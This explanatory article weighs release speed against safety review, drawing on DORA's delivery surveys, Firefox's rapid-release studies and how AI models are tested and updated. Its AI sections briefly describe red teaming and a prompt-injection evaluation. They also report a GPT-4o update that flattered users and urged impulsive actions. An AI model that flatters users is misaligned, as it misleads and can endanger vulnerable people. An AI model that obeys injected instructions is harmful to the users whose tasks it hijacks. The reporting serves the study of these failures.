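# What software delivery research shows about trading safety review against release speed

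## What do release speed, safety review and stability mean?

Software delivery research studies how teams put changes to a program into live use, how often they do so and how often it goes wrong. Each time a programmer finishes a change, the team can release it today or hold it back for more checking. Releasing it today risks exposing every user to a fault. Most incidents at Google follow a push of new code or configuration, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services. Waiting also does damage, because many changes are repairs. While a security patch waits for release, attackers can still use the hole it closes.

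Companies that build AI models face the same choice with different checks. Before they release a new version, they test whether it has dangerous abilities and ask people to try to make it misbehave. These checks take time, and may delay an update that improves how the model answers a suicidal user.

### A software change, from commit to rollback

For example, a programmer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates delivery charges. She commits the change, which means recording it in version control, the system that stores every past state of the code. A server then builds the code into a runnable program and runs automated tests, such as one that checks whether an order to Norway still gets the right price. These tests are the first gate, which is any check that a change must pass before release.

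Safety review usually includes human review as well. In peer review, a second programmer on the team reads the change and approves it. Many organisations also send changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the delivery team that approves or rejects them. One reason is segregation of duties, a common regulatory rule that nobody may approve their own change. Peer review can also satisfy that rule, according to *Streamlining change approval* by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud research programme whose surveys supply much of the evidence on release speed. Some teams require human approval at the end of the process. The AWS News Blog describes a model pipeline from Amazon's cloud business in which someone must manually approve the program after it has run in the test environments and before it reaches customers.

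Much of the time before a change is released can be spent waiting. *Going faster with continuous delivery*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, reports that when Amazon measured its own teams, a change took 16 days on average to get from check-in to live use. Building and deploying the code took less than an hour. For almost 14 days, the change waited for someone to start a build, run the tests or deploy it. A long delay before release is therefore poor evidence that anyone spent long examining the change.

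Once the change has passed its gates, a cautious team uses a staged rollout, which Google calls canarying. The team gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens access if no problem appears. Suppose the new delivery-charge code makes 20% of requests fail. If only 5% of traffic gets it, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, instead of 20%, and the team can compare errors in that 5% with errors in the remaining 95%. Releasing more often leaves less time for this comparison. A team that releases daily cannot watch each version for a week unless it runs several trials at once, and Google advises against that because overlapping trials contaminate each other's results.

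If the comparison looks bad, the team performs a rollback, returning to the previous version. Sometimes the team can instead use a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program runs. AWS's *Implement change* explains that this lets a team switch off a faulty feature and leave the rest of the release in place.

Teams differ widely in how often they go through this process. Rapid release means a cycle of weeks or less instead of many months. Release frequency also affects batch size, the number of changes released together. A team that finishes 120 changes a month puts three in each release if it releases 40 times, and all 120 in one if it releases once.

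### The five DORA measures

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines five numbers that summarize this path. The table applies them to an invented service, the shop's checkout, in a month with 40 deployments, of which two failed and three were unplanned.

| Measure | Meaning | Checkout service |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often the team puts changes into live use | 40 a month, about two per working day |
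| Lead time for changes | Time from committing a change to version control to its running in live use | 6 hours for the median change |
| Failed deployment recovery time | How long it takes to recover from a deployment that failed | 20 minutes and 100 minutes, a mean of 60 |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair or reversal | 2 ÷ 40 = 5% |
| Rework rate | Share of deployments that were unplanned and responded to an incident | 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5% |

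The two instability measures count some of the same problems, but not all. Suppose the team resolved its first failure in 20 minutes by sending traffic back to the old version. The second failure needed new code, which went live after 100 minutes and was one of the three unplanned deployments. The other two unplanned deployments fixed faults that had gone unnoticed for weeks. Those faults raise this month's rework rate but never counted towards the change fail rate, because nobody had to step in when the faulty code first went out.

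DORA groups the first three measures as throughput, meaning how many changes get through, and the last two as instability, meaning how badly deployments go. It used to count recovery time, now under throughput, as a measure of stability. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) traces the revisions. Until 2023 the recovery measure also covered failures with outside causes, such as a data centre losing power; since then it has covered only failures caused by a change. DORA added the rework rate in 2024. A stability result from 2016 and an instability result from 2025 therefore combine different measures, which matters when comparing surveys across those years.

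A team can have a higher change fail rate but fewer failures. If a second checkout team deploys four times a month and has one failure, its change fail rate is 25%. That is five times the first team's rate, even though the first team had two failures. The measures also don't account for severity. A deployment that hides the "pay" button for ten minutes and one that charges ten thousand customers twice each count as one failure.

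Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, recommends applying the measures to one service at a time, since comparing a mobile app with a mainframe is misleading. He also lists large language models among the products they suit (Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*). Developers can use the measures to time a model's release, but their checks before release look rather different from the online shop's tests.

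### A model update, from training to monitoring

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, divides development into stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, alternating between further training and tests. Finally, they build a system by combining the model with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models.

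A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves harmfully. Testing can begin well before the model is finished. Anthropic tested several snapshots taken during the training of the model it released in September 2026 as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic then based its risk judgement on the release candidate, which is the version it intended to ship, and on the trend across the earlier snapshots. Some testers used an earlier snapshot that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

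In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods for testing AI agents, recommends using both, because automated attacks cover more cases and human attackers probe more deeply. After red teaming, the survey recommends a "shadow mode", in which the agent works on real inputs but cannot write to outside systems or take any irreversible action.

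Evaluations and red teaming work as gates only if a bad result can stop the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety evaluations that could block a release in spring 2025 dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, but OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress over time.

At release, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Access may widen in stages. OpenAI tries candidate updates on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences and how much they use the product. This resembles a staged software rollout, with user approval measured instead of error rates. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity.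 Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. After release, the developer monitors how the system behaves in use and prepares the next change.

That next change need not involve new weights. A model update is any change to a deployed AI system, and the kinds differ greatly in cost:

- A new model, with fresh pre-training, takes months.
- Further post-training changes the weights of an existing model. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that it had tested separately.
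- A developer can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, in an evening. Anthropic largely relied on such edits when an earlier model, released in June 2026, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, as the company reports in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- Developers also change the tools a model can use and the safeguards around it. Anthropic had altered one of Fable 5's new safeguards within two days of release.

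Changes that take little work can matter as much as those that take a lot. In one test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured its resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a code file. The safeguards passed about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through a response from the older model, and none succeeded against the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Changing the rule for passing requests on could therefore make the product more or less vulnerable to attack, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

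### Stability, security and safety

People use "safe" for three outcomes, and software can achieve one without the others. Stability is whether the service works, and in particular whether it keeps working after a change. Security is whether someone can attack it. Safety is whether people come to harm. A login page that never goes down but shows customers each other's addresses is stable but insecure. An outage in a hospital's prescribing system endangers patients, while hardly anyone suffers when a recipe site goes offline.

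An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 failed because of what the model said. OpenAI finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April, after most of its tests had looked good. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company began a rollback on the Monday, which took about a day. DORA's measures would record one failed deployment with a recovery time of roughly four days, provided that a rollback begun three days later still counts as immediate. They would record the same if the update had broken the login button, because they cover the intervention and the recovery time but not the harm itself.

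Loose wording makes it easy to confuse stability with safety. Harvey writes that the DORA measures focus on a team's ability to deliver software "safely, quickly, and efficiently", but "safely" can only mean with few failed deployments, since that is what the measures cover. Even as a description of whether a service works, DORA's definition of stability is narrow, because it leaves out response speed and availability. DORA treats these as part of reliability, which it separates from delivery performance.

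Most research on release speed measures stability rather than security. This is true of the DORA surveys and of a financial regulator's data on about a million technology changes, which covers the incidents those changes caused. DORA does ask about "keeping information safe", but only as one part of how respondents rate a product's performance. Studies of projects that moved to rapid release mostly count bugs, though some count vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Research on security debt comes closer to measuring security. Security debt means known security flaws that an organisation has left unfixed, for more than a year in the most common definition. A count of these flaws measures exposure to attack but gives little indication of how many attacks succeeded.

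The AI developers' own evaluations come closest to measuring harm to people systematically. Anthropic's September card covers how the model responds to users who talk about suicide and how well it resists prompt injection. The prompt injection evaluation is a security test, although it appears in a chapter entitled "Agentic safety". The card does not cover failed deployments or outages.

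## Do teams that release more often fail more often?

DORA has reported for years that the teams that release most often are also among the most stable. Those teams can still have more failures in total than slow ones, because they deploy much more often. The surveys are weak evidence that a slow team would become more stable just by releasing more often.

### How DORA surveys software teams

DORA's evidence comes mainly from a questionnaire, which it ran roughly once a year until 2025. Many respondents are developers, but product managers, team leads and chief technology officers answer too, Harvey told GOTO, a software conference organiser. Nearly 5,000 people answered the 2025 survey, which ran from 13 June to 21 July, according to DORA's report.

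Respondents estimate their results by choosing from a set of ranges, rather than supplying deployment records. For the change fail rate, DORA asks roughly what percentage of releases degraded the service and then needed a fix, and offers seven ranges: 0–2%, 2–4%, 4–8% and so on, up to more than 64%. In 2025 the median answer was 8–16%. For deployment frequency, the median answer was between once a week and once a month, while 16% of respondents reported releasing several times a day.

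These bands are wide enough to hide large differences. A team whose change fail rate climbs from 9% to 15% stays in the same band. The highest frequency band includes both a team that deploys twice a day and Amazon, which made 136,000 deployments a day in 2015, according to the report's foreword. DORA intends the measures for a single service, but it asks how often "your organization" deploys. Someone at a company with 100 services, each updated weekly, could truthfully choose the highest band.

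The question about failures covers only degraded service, so respondents may well leave out security breaches.

DORA combines the answers using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that rise and fall together. If people who report a high change fail rate also tend to report a high rework rate, researchers can treat both answers as signs of "instability", which they can't observe directly, and merge them into one score.

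Cluster analysis then sorts respondents into groups with similar scores. For years DORA labelled these groups low, medium, high and elite. Stephens (2025), an analyst at RedMonk, which has Google as a client, points out in *DORA 2025* that DORA redrew the groups from each year's answers instead of using fixed standards. A team could therefore drop out of the elite group without getting worse, because other teams had improved.

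### How the claim arose

The surveys began at Puppet, a company that sold tools for managing servers. More than 4,000 people completed its 2012 survey, and the first *State of DevOps* report followed in 2013, according to a history by DX, a firm that measures developers' productivity. DevOps is the practice of having programmers work closely with the people who run their software. Gene Kim and Jez Humble, who had both written about software delivery, worked on the report.

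At the time, many companies deployed once a year. Kim recalls in his foreword to DORA's 2025 report that each deployment took hundreds of manual steps and often caused chaos despite careful planning. Deploying infrequently seemed prudent, but the 2013 research suggested to him that several deployments a day was reasonable, and that reliability seemed to require smaller deployments made far more often.

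Kim and Humble developed the research with Nicole Forsgren, and the three published their findings in *Accelerate* (2018). Google acquired DORA the same year. In the summary of its 2019 report, DORA wrote that speed and stability "go hand-in-hand" and that its results refuted the idea of an inherent trade-off between them. By 2025 it was calling the trade-off a myth.

Part of this link came from the way DORA grouped its measures. Until 2024, it used recovery time as one of its two measures of stability, along with change fail rate. But recovery time depends heavily on release speed. A team that can release any change within an hour can release a fix just as quickly, while a team that normally takes two weeks needs an emergency process. Fast teams would therefore score well on one of the two stability measures even if their deployments failed as often as everyone else's.

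Stephens writes that the change fail rate, which counts failures directly, consistently behaved as an outlier from the other three measures. This is why DORA reclassified recovery time as a measure of throughput and added the rework rate. If frequent release and rare failure had been closely linked, the change fail rate should have moved with the other measures. The older surveys are therefore better evidence that fast teams recover quickly than that they seldom fail.

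### The seven profiles of 2025

In 2025 DORA replaced its low-to-elite groups with seven profiles. It produced them by clustering respondents on throughput, instability and six other scores that cover the product, the team and how people feel about their work, including burnout.

| Profile | Share of respondents | Throughput, as DORA describes it | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundational challenges | 10% | Low | Low |
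| 2. The legacy bottleneck | 11% | Regular updates | Low |
| 3. Constrained by process | 17% | Inefficient processes | High |
| 4. High impact, low cadence | 7% | Low | Low |
| 5. Stable and methodical | 15% | Low | High |
| 6. Pragmatic performers | 20% | Above average | High |
| 7. Harmonious high-achiever | 20% | High | High |

Profiles 6 and 7, which together include 40% of respondents, are both fast and stable. If the respondents' answers can be trusted, this is good evidence that a team can release often without an unusual number of its deployments failing.

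The 15% in profile 5 release slowly, report high stability and good products, and have little burnout. A team evidently does not need to release often to be stable. DORA describes this group's pace as deliberate and sustainable, and nothing in the profile suggests that releasing faster would make them more stable.

Releasing slowly doesn't guarantee stability either. Profiles 1 and 4, which together make up 17% of respondents, are slow and unstable.

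DORA wrongly offers profile 4 as proof that "speed without stability" is dangerous, in a passage beside a chart that plots the seven profiles by throughput and instability. The teams in this profile are not fast, because DORA describes them two pages earlier as having low throughput, and "low cadence" is part of the profile's name. DORA's list of corrections to the report, last updated on 25 September 2025, fixes typing errors and chart labels but not this passage.

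Without profile 4, the report has no profile that is clearly fast and unstable. Profile 2 comes closest, since its teams deliver regular updates and face frequent failures. Cluster analysis can't show that fast, unstable teams are rare, because it places each respondent in the group they most resemble across all eight scores, and only two of those scores concern delivery. A team that releases daily and often breaks things, but likes its work and its product, could be placed in a group whose average member is slow.

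The chart's throughput axis is marked from −0.3 to 0.3 and its instability axis from −0.5 to 1.5, a difference DORA does not discuss. If the two axes use the same units, the profiles differ much more in how badly deployments go than in how fast teams release, so the "fast" and "slow" groups may be closer in speed than their names suggest.

The 2025 results rule out a strict trade-off, in which every fast team must be less stable than every slow one, but hardly anyone would defend that claim. A manager is more likely to worry that their own team, with its present tests and staff, would cause more failures if it released more often, and comparing different teams doesn't show whether it would.

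### A lower failure rate can mean more failures

A team with a lower change fail rate can still have more failures, as with the two checkout teams. Recovery time matters too. In another invented example with two teams, each failure takes the service down until the team recovers.

| | Slower team | Faster team |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments a month | 10 | 200 |
| Change fail rate | 10% | 3% |
| Failures a month | 1 | 6 |
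| Recovery time per failure | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Downtime a month | 24 hours | 6 hours |

The faster team has a much lower change fail rate than the slower team and a quarter of the downtime, but six times as many failures. It would need a change fail rate of 0.5% to reduce its failures to one a month.

Which team does better depends on what a failure does, because recovering quickly only helps with harm that builds up over time or that the team can reverse. An online shop loses sales for as long as it is down, so it should prefer six hours of downtime to 24. If each failure instead emails some patients' records to the wrong people, the damage is done within seconds, and recovering in an hour does not get the records back. In that case the slower team does less harm, as long as the failures are equally serious.

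The 2025 survey answers suggest that many of the fastest teams have more failures a month than average teams, which is easy to miss because DORA emphasizes failure rates. About 16.2% of respondents said they deployed several times a day, but only 8.5% reported a change fail rate of 2% or less. So even if everyone in that second group deployed several times a day, nearly half of the fastest respondents must have had a rate above 2%. A team that deploys twice on each of 21 working days and fails 2% of the time has 0.84 failures a month. A team in the middle band on both measures deploys at most about 4.3 times a month and fails at most 16% of the time, so it has at most about 0.7 failures a month. This rough calculation assumes that the same people answered both questions and that "several times a day" means every working day.

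### Would speeding up make a team more stable?

Good tests and skilled engineers help a team both release often and avoid failures, so they could produce the whole pattern in DORA's surveys even if speed itself did harm.

Suppose 100 teams have good automated tests and 100 have poor ones. Suppose also that releasing daily instead of monthly raises any team's change fail rate by half, from 2% to 3% with good tests and from 10% to 15% with poor ones. Good tests make teams more confident about releasing, so 90 of the teams with good tests release daily, compared with only 10 of the teams with poor tests.

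| | Release daily | Release monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Good tests | 90 teams at 3% | 10 teams at 2% |
| Poor tests | 10 teams at 15% | 90 teams at 10% |
| Average change fail rate | 4.2% | 9.2% |

In a survey of these teams, those that release daily would have less than half the change fail rate of those that release monthly. Yet every monthly team's change fail rate would rise if it switched to daily releases.

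These numbers are invented, but DORA's own results point to common causes of this kind. In 2019, elite teams were 24 times more likely than low performers to have all five cloud computing capabilities that DORA considered essential. In Kim's account of the 2013 findings, frequent deployment worked for teams that had automated builds and tests, close monitoring of the live system, and software divided so that each team could release its part independently, so the findings may not apply to teams without these.

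Stability may also lead to speed, because managers tend to let a team release freely if its deployments rarely go wrong, and to add checks after a bad outage. A single survey records each team once, so it can't show whether a team's failures rose or fell after the team sped up.

Derek DeBellis, DORA's lead researcher, told DX that the programme uses structural equation modelling, a method that estimates several assumed causal links at once. The method can show that the data fit a theory in which, say, automated testing improves throughput and stability. But the directions of the links come largely from the theory, and a theory with some of the links reversed might fit the data about as well.

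Getting faster does not always seem to bring stability. In the 2025 survey, people who used AI more reported both higher throughput and higher instability.

DORA's more careful statements fit this evidence better than the word "myth" does. In a post on the 2024 report, Google Cloud invited teams to treat the findings as hypotheses and try to replicate them in their own setting. In KubeFM's *Why Better Metrics Do Not Guarantee Better Delivery* (2026), Harvey says that teams get better results by improving their underlying capabilities, and that targeting the metrics directly does not work. If he is right, ordering a team to deploy twice as often with the same tests and tools should not be expected to improve stability.

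Companies have often read the surveys as giving that order. Stephens says the industry was always wrong to use the results as benchmarks, because DORA meant to describe patterns, not grade teams. That understates DORA's own responsibility. Its 2025 report calls the two fast and stable profiles a benchmark that organisations can strive for. In April 2026 DORA also updated the industry benchmarks in its Quick Check, an online questionnaire that teams use to compare themselves with others.

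### Can the answers be trusted?

Critics have attacked the survey data since well before the AI boom. Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, praises a 2015 paper from the programme for choosing its measures by their effect on business costs, but he doesn't think its survey data were reliable enough to support its conclusions. *Accelerate* rests on the same kind of data from the following two years. *A review of Accelerate* admires the work that went into the book but questions its claim to have scientifically validated a set of practices, and calls its use of statistical language sloppy.

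The researchers answered the complaint about surveys by arguing that all data can be bad, whether they come from people or from systems, according to a TechBeacon article on three years of the research. This is fair, since a monitoring tool can miss an outage and leave it out of the log. Their remedy was psychometrics, the branch of statistics for measuring things like attitudes through questions. Forsgren explained in a 2016 talk to system administrators that they reused questions validated by earlier studies where they could, and piloted the wording of new ones. Then they checked statistically that questions about the same thing got similar answers and that questions about different things didn't.

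Those checks catch confusing questions but are much weaker against optimism. A team lead who is proud of her team might report a change fail rate of 7% when the records would show 12%, and a lead time of one day when it is really three. Because both errors flatter the team, her answers still agree with each other. A gloomier colleague on an identical team might err in the other direction. If enough respondents differ in this way, the survey will show that faster teams are more stable, even if speed and stability are unrelated.

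The 2025 profiles are especially prone to this problem because all eight scores come from one person's impressions. Stephens doubts that developers can accurately judge how well a product performs from their position. DORA's report says that teams measuring themselves don't always need precision, since people generally know whether things are getting better or worse. That general sense may be enough for a team discussing its own last few months, but it is a weak basis for comparing thousands of teams. This is one reason to consider records alongside the surveys, such as the financial regulator's data on about a million changes.

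Outsiders can check only some of this. DORA publishes its questions in *Survey Questions*, and its 2025 report gives the share of respondents who chose each band. It does not publish its raw data, according to a critical article on HackerNoon, which contrasts this with the British Polling Council's rule that members must release complete data tables within two working days. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a pollster's tables do not contain individual answers either. With DORA's individual answers, outsiders could count how many of the people who deploy several times a day also report a change fail rate above 16%.

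DORA is also part of Google, which sells cloud services, and DORA's 2019 report linked such services to elite performance. There is no sign that commercial interest biased the results, and Google Cloud describes the research as independent of any particular platform. Still, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) goes too far in calling DORA a neutral party with no product to sell. Circei tells readers to discount his own views because he heads a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams.

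There will be no new DORA survey this year to settle these doubts. In December 2025 DORA was still telling people to wait for the 2026 survey, but in early September 2026 it announced that it would not run one or publish a 2026 annual report, as Circei relates. DORA said it wanted to move faster than a yearly cycle allows and was doing more interviews and observation. Its May 2026 report on the financial return from AI, which DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) discusses, does not replace the annual data on delivery.

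Jennifer Riggins, a journalist who covered Google's decision to leave DORA, regrets the loss of the survey. In the interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), she says that DORA put about 150 questions to people at thousands of organisations, and that she doesn't know who could fill the gap. But a thirteenth survey of the same design would have added little to what we know about speed and stability. Observing the same teams from before they speed up until well afterwards could add more.

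## What happened to bugs and vulnerabilities when projects sped up their releases?

Researchers have followed one large project, the Firefox web browser, from before it sped up its releases until well afterwards. In 2011 its developer, Mozilla, switched from a major release every 12 to 18 months to one every six weeks. Bugs and crashes did not clearly increase. People disclosed about a tenth more security flaws in the fast version than in a slow-changing version that Mozilla maintained alongside it. But Mozilla changed much else about Firefox in those years, and the security comparison covers only publicly disclosed flaws.

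### How Firefox moved to six-week releases

Firefox 4, released in March 2011, was the last version on Mozilla's old schedule. Before then, a version could spend a year in early testing and another in beta, while Mozilla patched the current release with minor updates. Mozilla wanted to get new features to users sooner, partly because Firefox was losing users to Google's Chrome, which already released rapidly. Firefox 5 followed in June 2011.

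Mozilla put out a new release every six weeks, but each change took much longer than that to reach the public. Khomh, Adams and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (2015), describe a pipeline with four channels. New code entered the first channel, Nightly, as soon as developers finished it. Every six weeks Mozilla moved the code to the next channel, first Aurora, then Beta and finally the public release. Each channel had about ten times as many users as the one before, from an estimated 100,000 on Nightly to more than 100 million on the public release, so the pipeline was a kind of staged rollout.

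Mozilla was making major releases about ten times as often as before, but a new feature still spent 12 to 18 weeks in testing. Firefox is therefore weak evidence about teams that release a change within hours of writing it.

Some companies objected that they could not test a new browser version every six weeks. In January 2012 Mozilla gave them the Extended Support Release, which gets only security fixes for about a year and then catches up with the fast version's features.

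### Did Firefox crash more?

In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared Firefox 3.6 and 4 with Firefox 5 to 9. They used the crash reports that Firefox sends to Mozilla and the bugs that Mozilla's testers linked to those crashes. The 2015 study added data on the code itself and comments from two Mozilla quality engineers.

The two groups did not differ significantly in crash-related bugs reported per day or in crashes per day. This doesn't show that the rates were the same, because the researchers had only 11 rapid versions to study, including minor ones, and could easily have missed a moderate increase. Also, 23 of the 25 versions on the old schedule were minor updates, which mostly fix bugs, so new versions full of changes were compared mostly with patches.

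Other measures did change:

| Measure | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Median running time before a crash | About 11 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Median time to fix a bug reported after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | At least half, in almost every version | Less than half, in every version |
| Time until half of all crash reports came from the new version | 9 weeks, for Firefox 4 | 4 weeks, for Firefox 7 |

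The shorter running time, which looks like the worst result for rapid release, may not be entirely due to the faster schedule. One of the Mozilla engineers told Khomh and colleagues that the big drop came around Firefox 4 and was probably due to changes in that version. Firefox 4 was on the old schedule, so the six-week cycle can't explain a drop that began there. The other engineer suspected merging code from many parallel branches, about 30 of which were active at any one time. Rapid release could have caused any part of the drop that came from merging.

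The shorter median repair time doesn't show that developers worked faster, because it covers only bugs that someone fixed. Suppose a version has four easy bugs that take six days each and five hard ones that take 60. If developers fix all nine, the median is 60 days. If they put off the hard ones, the median falls to six days, although no bug was fixed any faster. One engineer explained the smaller share of fixed bugs in much the same way, saying that the harder ones "get pushed out to later releases".

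The timing of the research may have exaggerated both changes. The first study appeared in 2012, within months of the newest versions it covered. A bug in Firefox 8 that took a year to fix would have counted as unfixed, and its long repair time would have been left out of the median.

As the last row of the table shows, users moved to new versions sooner under the six-week schedule. This matters for security because a patch protects only the people who install it. However, nearly 20% of users stayed on an old version for a very long time, and many of these were companies that could not keep up with the new pace.

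Comparing the same browser before and after the switch avoids one weakness of DORA's surveys, which compare different teams. But Mozilla changed more than the schedule. The average number of developers working on Firefox each month rose from 145 to 227, and after Firefox 4, Mozilla started projects to cut memory use, make the browser feel faster and reduce crashes. If six-week releases caused more crashes, this work could have hidden the increase. The studies are good evidence that a large project can move to six-week releases without an obvious collapse in quality, but they can't isolate the effect of the schedule.

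### What happened to testing?

Mozilla's testers ran far fewer kinds of manual test on each version after the switch to rapid releases. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) examined 312,502 runs of 1,547 tests between 2006 and 2012. Most were simple checks, such as visiting two websites and pressing the "back" button. Testers used almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4, 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12.

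These totals make the change look somewhat larger than it was, because testers kept working on an old version for years while Mozilla issued minor updates to it. Per day, testers ran about as many different tests as before and repeated them more often. A Mozilla engineer saw the narrower scope as a strength. The team concentrated on areas that often broke, such as the Flash plug-in, and on risky new features, and spent less effort checking old functions.

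The community of testers shrank from a total of 6,010 people for the versions on the old schedule to 105 for the rapid versions. Mozilla partly compensated by nearly doubling its team of contract testers, but paid staff can't reproduce the variety of computers, websites and habits that thousands of volunteers bring. According to the engineer, Mozilla often did not hear about problems until after a release, which turned the first people to install it into "beta testers".

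Mäntylä and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the six-week schedule from the shorter time available in each cycle and from changes in testing as the project aged. Even after they allowed for both, rapid versions had fewer testers and fewer different tests per day. This makes it more likely that the new way of working contributed, though other Mozilla projects were also competing for testers. The data cover mostly manual tests, so they can't show how much of the lost coverage automated tests replaced. For example, Mozilla had fully automated its tests of other languages, so those no longer appeared in the records.

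The crash studies found no clear increase in bugs after release, although cutting the manual tests this much should have caused one if those tests had been catching many serious bugs. Either many of the dropped tests had been finding little, or other checks replaced them. Less reassuringly, the researchers also say that a larger community might have caught the faults that made the newer versions crash sooner.

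### Did fixes reach users sooner?

Finished fixes took longer to reach Firefox users after the project moved to a rapid, six-week release schedule. *Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay of Fixed Issues* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) traced 72,114 reports of bugs and requested features. The median wait between a developer finishing the work and users receiving it was 104 days under the six-week schedule, up from 54 days under the old one. Developers finished the work sooner, in a median of 11 days instead of 19, and the total time from report to release hardly differed.

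The pipeline accounts for the wait almost exactly. A change that enters Nightly at the start of a six-week period reaches the public 18 weeks (126 days) later, and one that enters at the end waits 12 weeks (84 days). The midpoint is 105 days, one day more than the observed median.

The old schedule was faster than it sounds because Mozilla did not hold every fix for the next major release. It issued 104 minor updates between Firefox 1.0 and 4.0, and the fixes in them waited a median of 25 days. Counting major and minor releases together, the median gap between releases was 40 days before the switch and 42 after. But work that had to wait for a major version reached users sooner under the six-week schedule.

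Waits also became more predictable. The wait for a typical fix differed from the median by 64 days under the old schedule and 17 days under the new one. Mozilla could still ship urgent security fixes in unscheduled releases, so the 104-day median doesn't measure how long users waited for critical patches.

This Firefox finding has the clearest cause, because the length of the pipeline largely determines the wait. Da Costa and colleagues also checked whether the changes had become larger, or whether Mozilla was releasing more new features and fewer repairs, but neither explained the difference.

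Of the 14 Mozilla contributors who commented on the result, six agreed and five disagreed. One of those who disagreed insisted that the old model was "much much slower", and another later said he had misunderstood the question. Developers can evidently be wrong about the speed of a project they work on every day, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys that ask them how fast they deliver.

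### Vulnerabilities in the fast and slow versions

*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared the security of Firefox's slow version, the Extended Support Release, with that of the fast version from Firefox 10 in January 2012 to Firefox 20 in April 2013. The two started from the same code and then diverged, which made the slow version close to a control group. Across the rapid releases studied, from Firefox 5 onwards, Mozilla added an average of about 290,000 lines of code per release and removed about 160,000. An update to the slow version added about 4,700 lines on average.

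People disclosed 465 vulnerabilities in the fast version and 420 in the slow one. All 420 also affected the fast version, so they were in older code that both versions shared. A company that chose the slow version to be safe still had about 90% of the fast version's known vulnerabilities. If new code were especially dangerous, the difference should have been much larger.

The comparison avoids many problems of comparing different years, because both versions faced the same attackers and bug hunters at the same time. But the fast version received new features while the slow one received almost none until its yearly jump. The study therefore comes closer to measuring the effect of adding features than the effect of releasing them frequently. To isolate release speed, Mozilla would have had to add the same features to both versions, every six weeks in one and in a single yearly batch in the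 other.

Clark's team also looked at vulnerability disclosures over time. The average rose by more than a third, from 22 every six weeks in the two years before the switch to 30 in the two years after. The researchers nevertheless report no substantial increase, pointing out that the number varied greatly between periods and that most of the flaws were in older code.

The increase is probably larger than those averages suggest. Going by the dates in the paper, several of the supposed six-week periods after the switch lasted only 9 to 21 days. Dividing total disclosures by the actual time elapsed gives about 33 every six weeks after the switch, compared with about 21 before it, a rise of roughly half.

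A rise of that size does not show that faster releases made Firefox less secure, because more people looking, or better tools, may have turned up more flaws in old code. But it does weaken the claim that disclosures stayed about the same, so the side-by-side comparison is better evidence that six-week releases did little visible damage to security.

### Does new code get a honeymoon?

Clark and colleagues explain their results by a "honeymoon" after each release, when attackers need time to understand the new code and adapt their tools to it. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found a fairly long period before anyone disclosed the first vulnerability in a new product, after which disclosures sped up. Most ordinary bugs, by contrast, tend to turn up early.

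On this view, each rapid release gives part of the browser a new honeymoon period, because Mozilla may have rewritten or removed a piece of code by the time attackers understand it. Old code lacks this protection because attackers have had years to study it. Firefox 19 fits this account. It introduced 35 new vulnerabilities, 70% of which were disclosed only around the release of Firefox 21, 12 weeks later.

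Part of the evidence has a simpler explanation, though, which is that most of Firefox is old code. While an average version was current, 97% of its known vulnerabilities were in older code. Khomh and colleagues counted about 4.7 million lines in late 2011, so 290,000 new lines would be about 6% of the browser. If vulnerabilities were spread evenly, about 94% would be in older code anyway. This figure is rough because the two teams counted lines differently, but it is close enough to 97% to leave little for the honeymoon to explain.

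The comparison between the fast and slow versions is better evidence for the honeymoon. From Firefox 11 to Firefox 16, Mozilla added almost 1.9 million lines to the fast version but not to the slow one. Few of the known vulnerabilities came from those lines. That is a small share for so much code, even if the total counts many lines more than once because developers rewrote them.

A low number of disclosures is still poor evidence of a low number of flaws. The study ended with Firefox 20, so a flaw introduced in 2012 and found in 2016 does not appear in it. The new code "surely contains vulnerabilities", according to the study. A honeymoon delays their discovery, but they remain in the code unless Mozilla happens to replace it. The data also omit flaws that attackers find and keep secret, because outsiders can't distinguish these from flaws that nobody has found.

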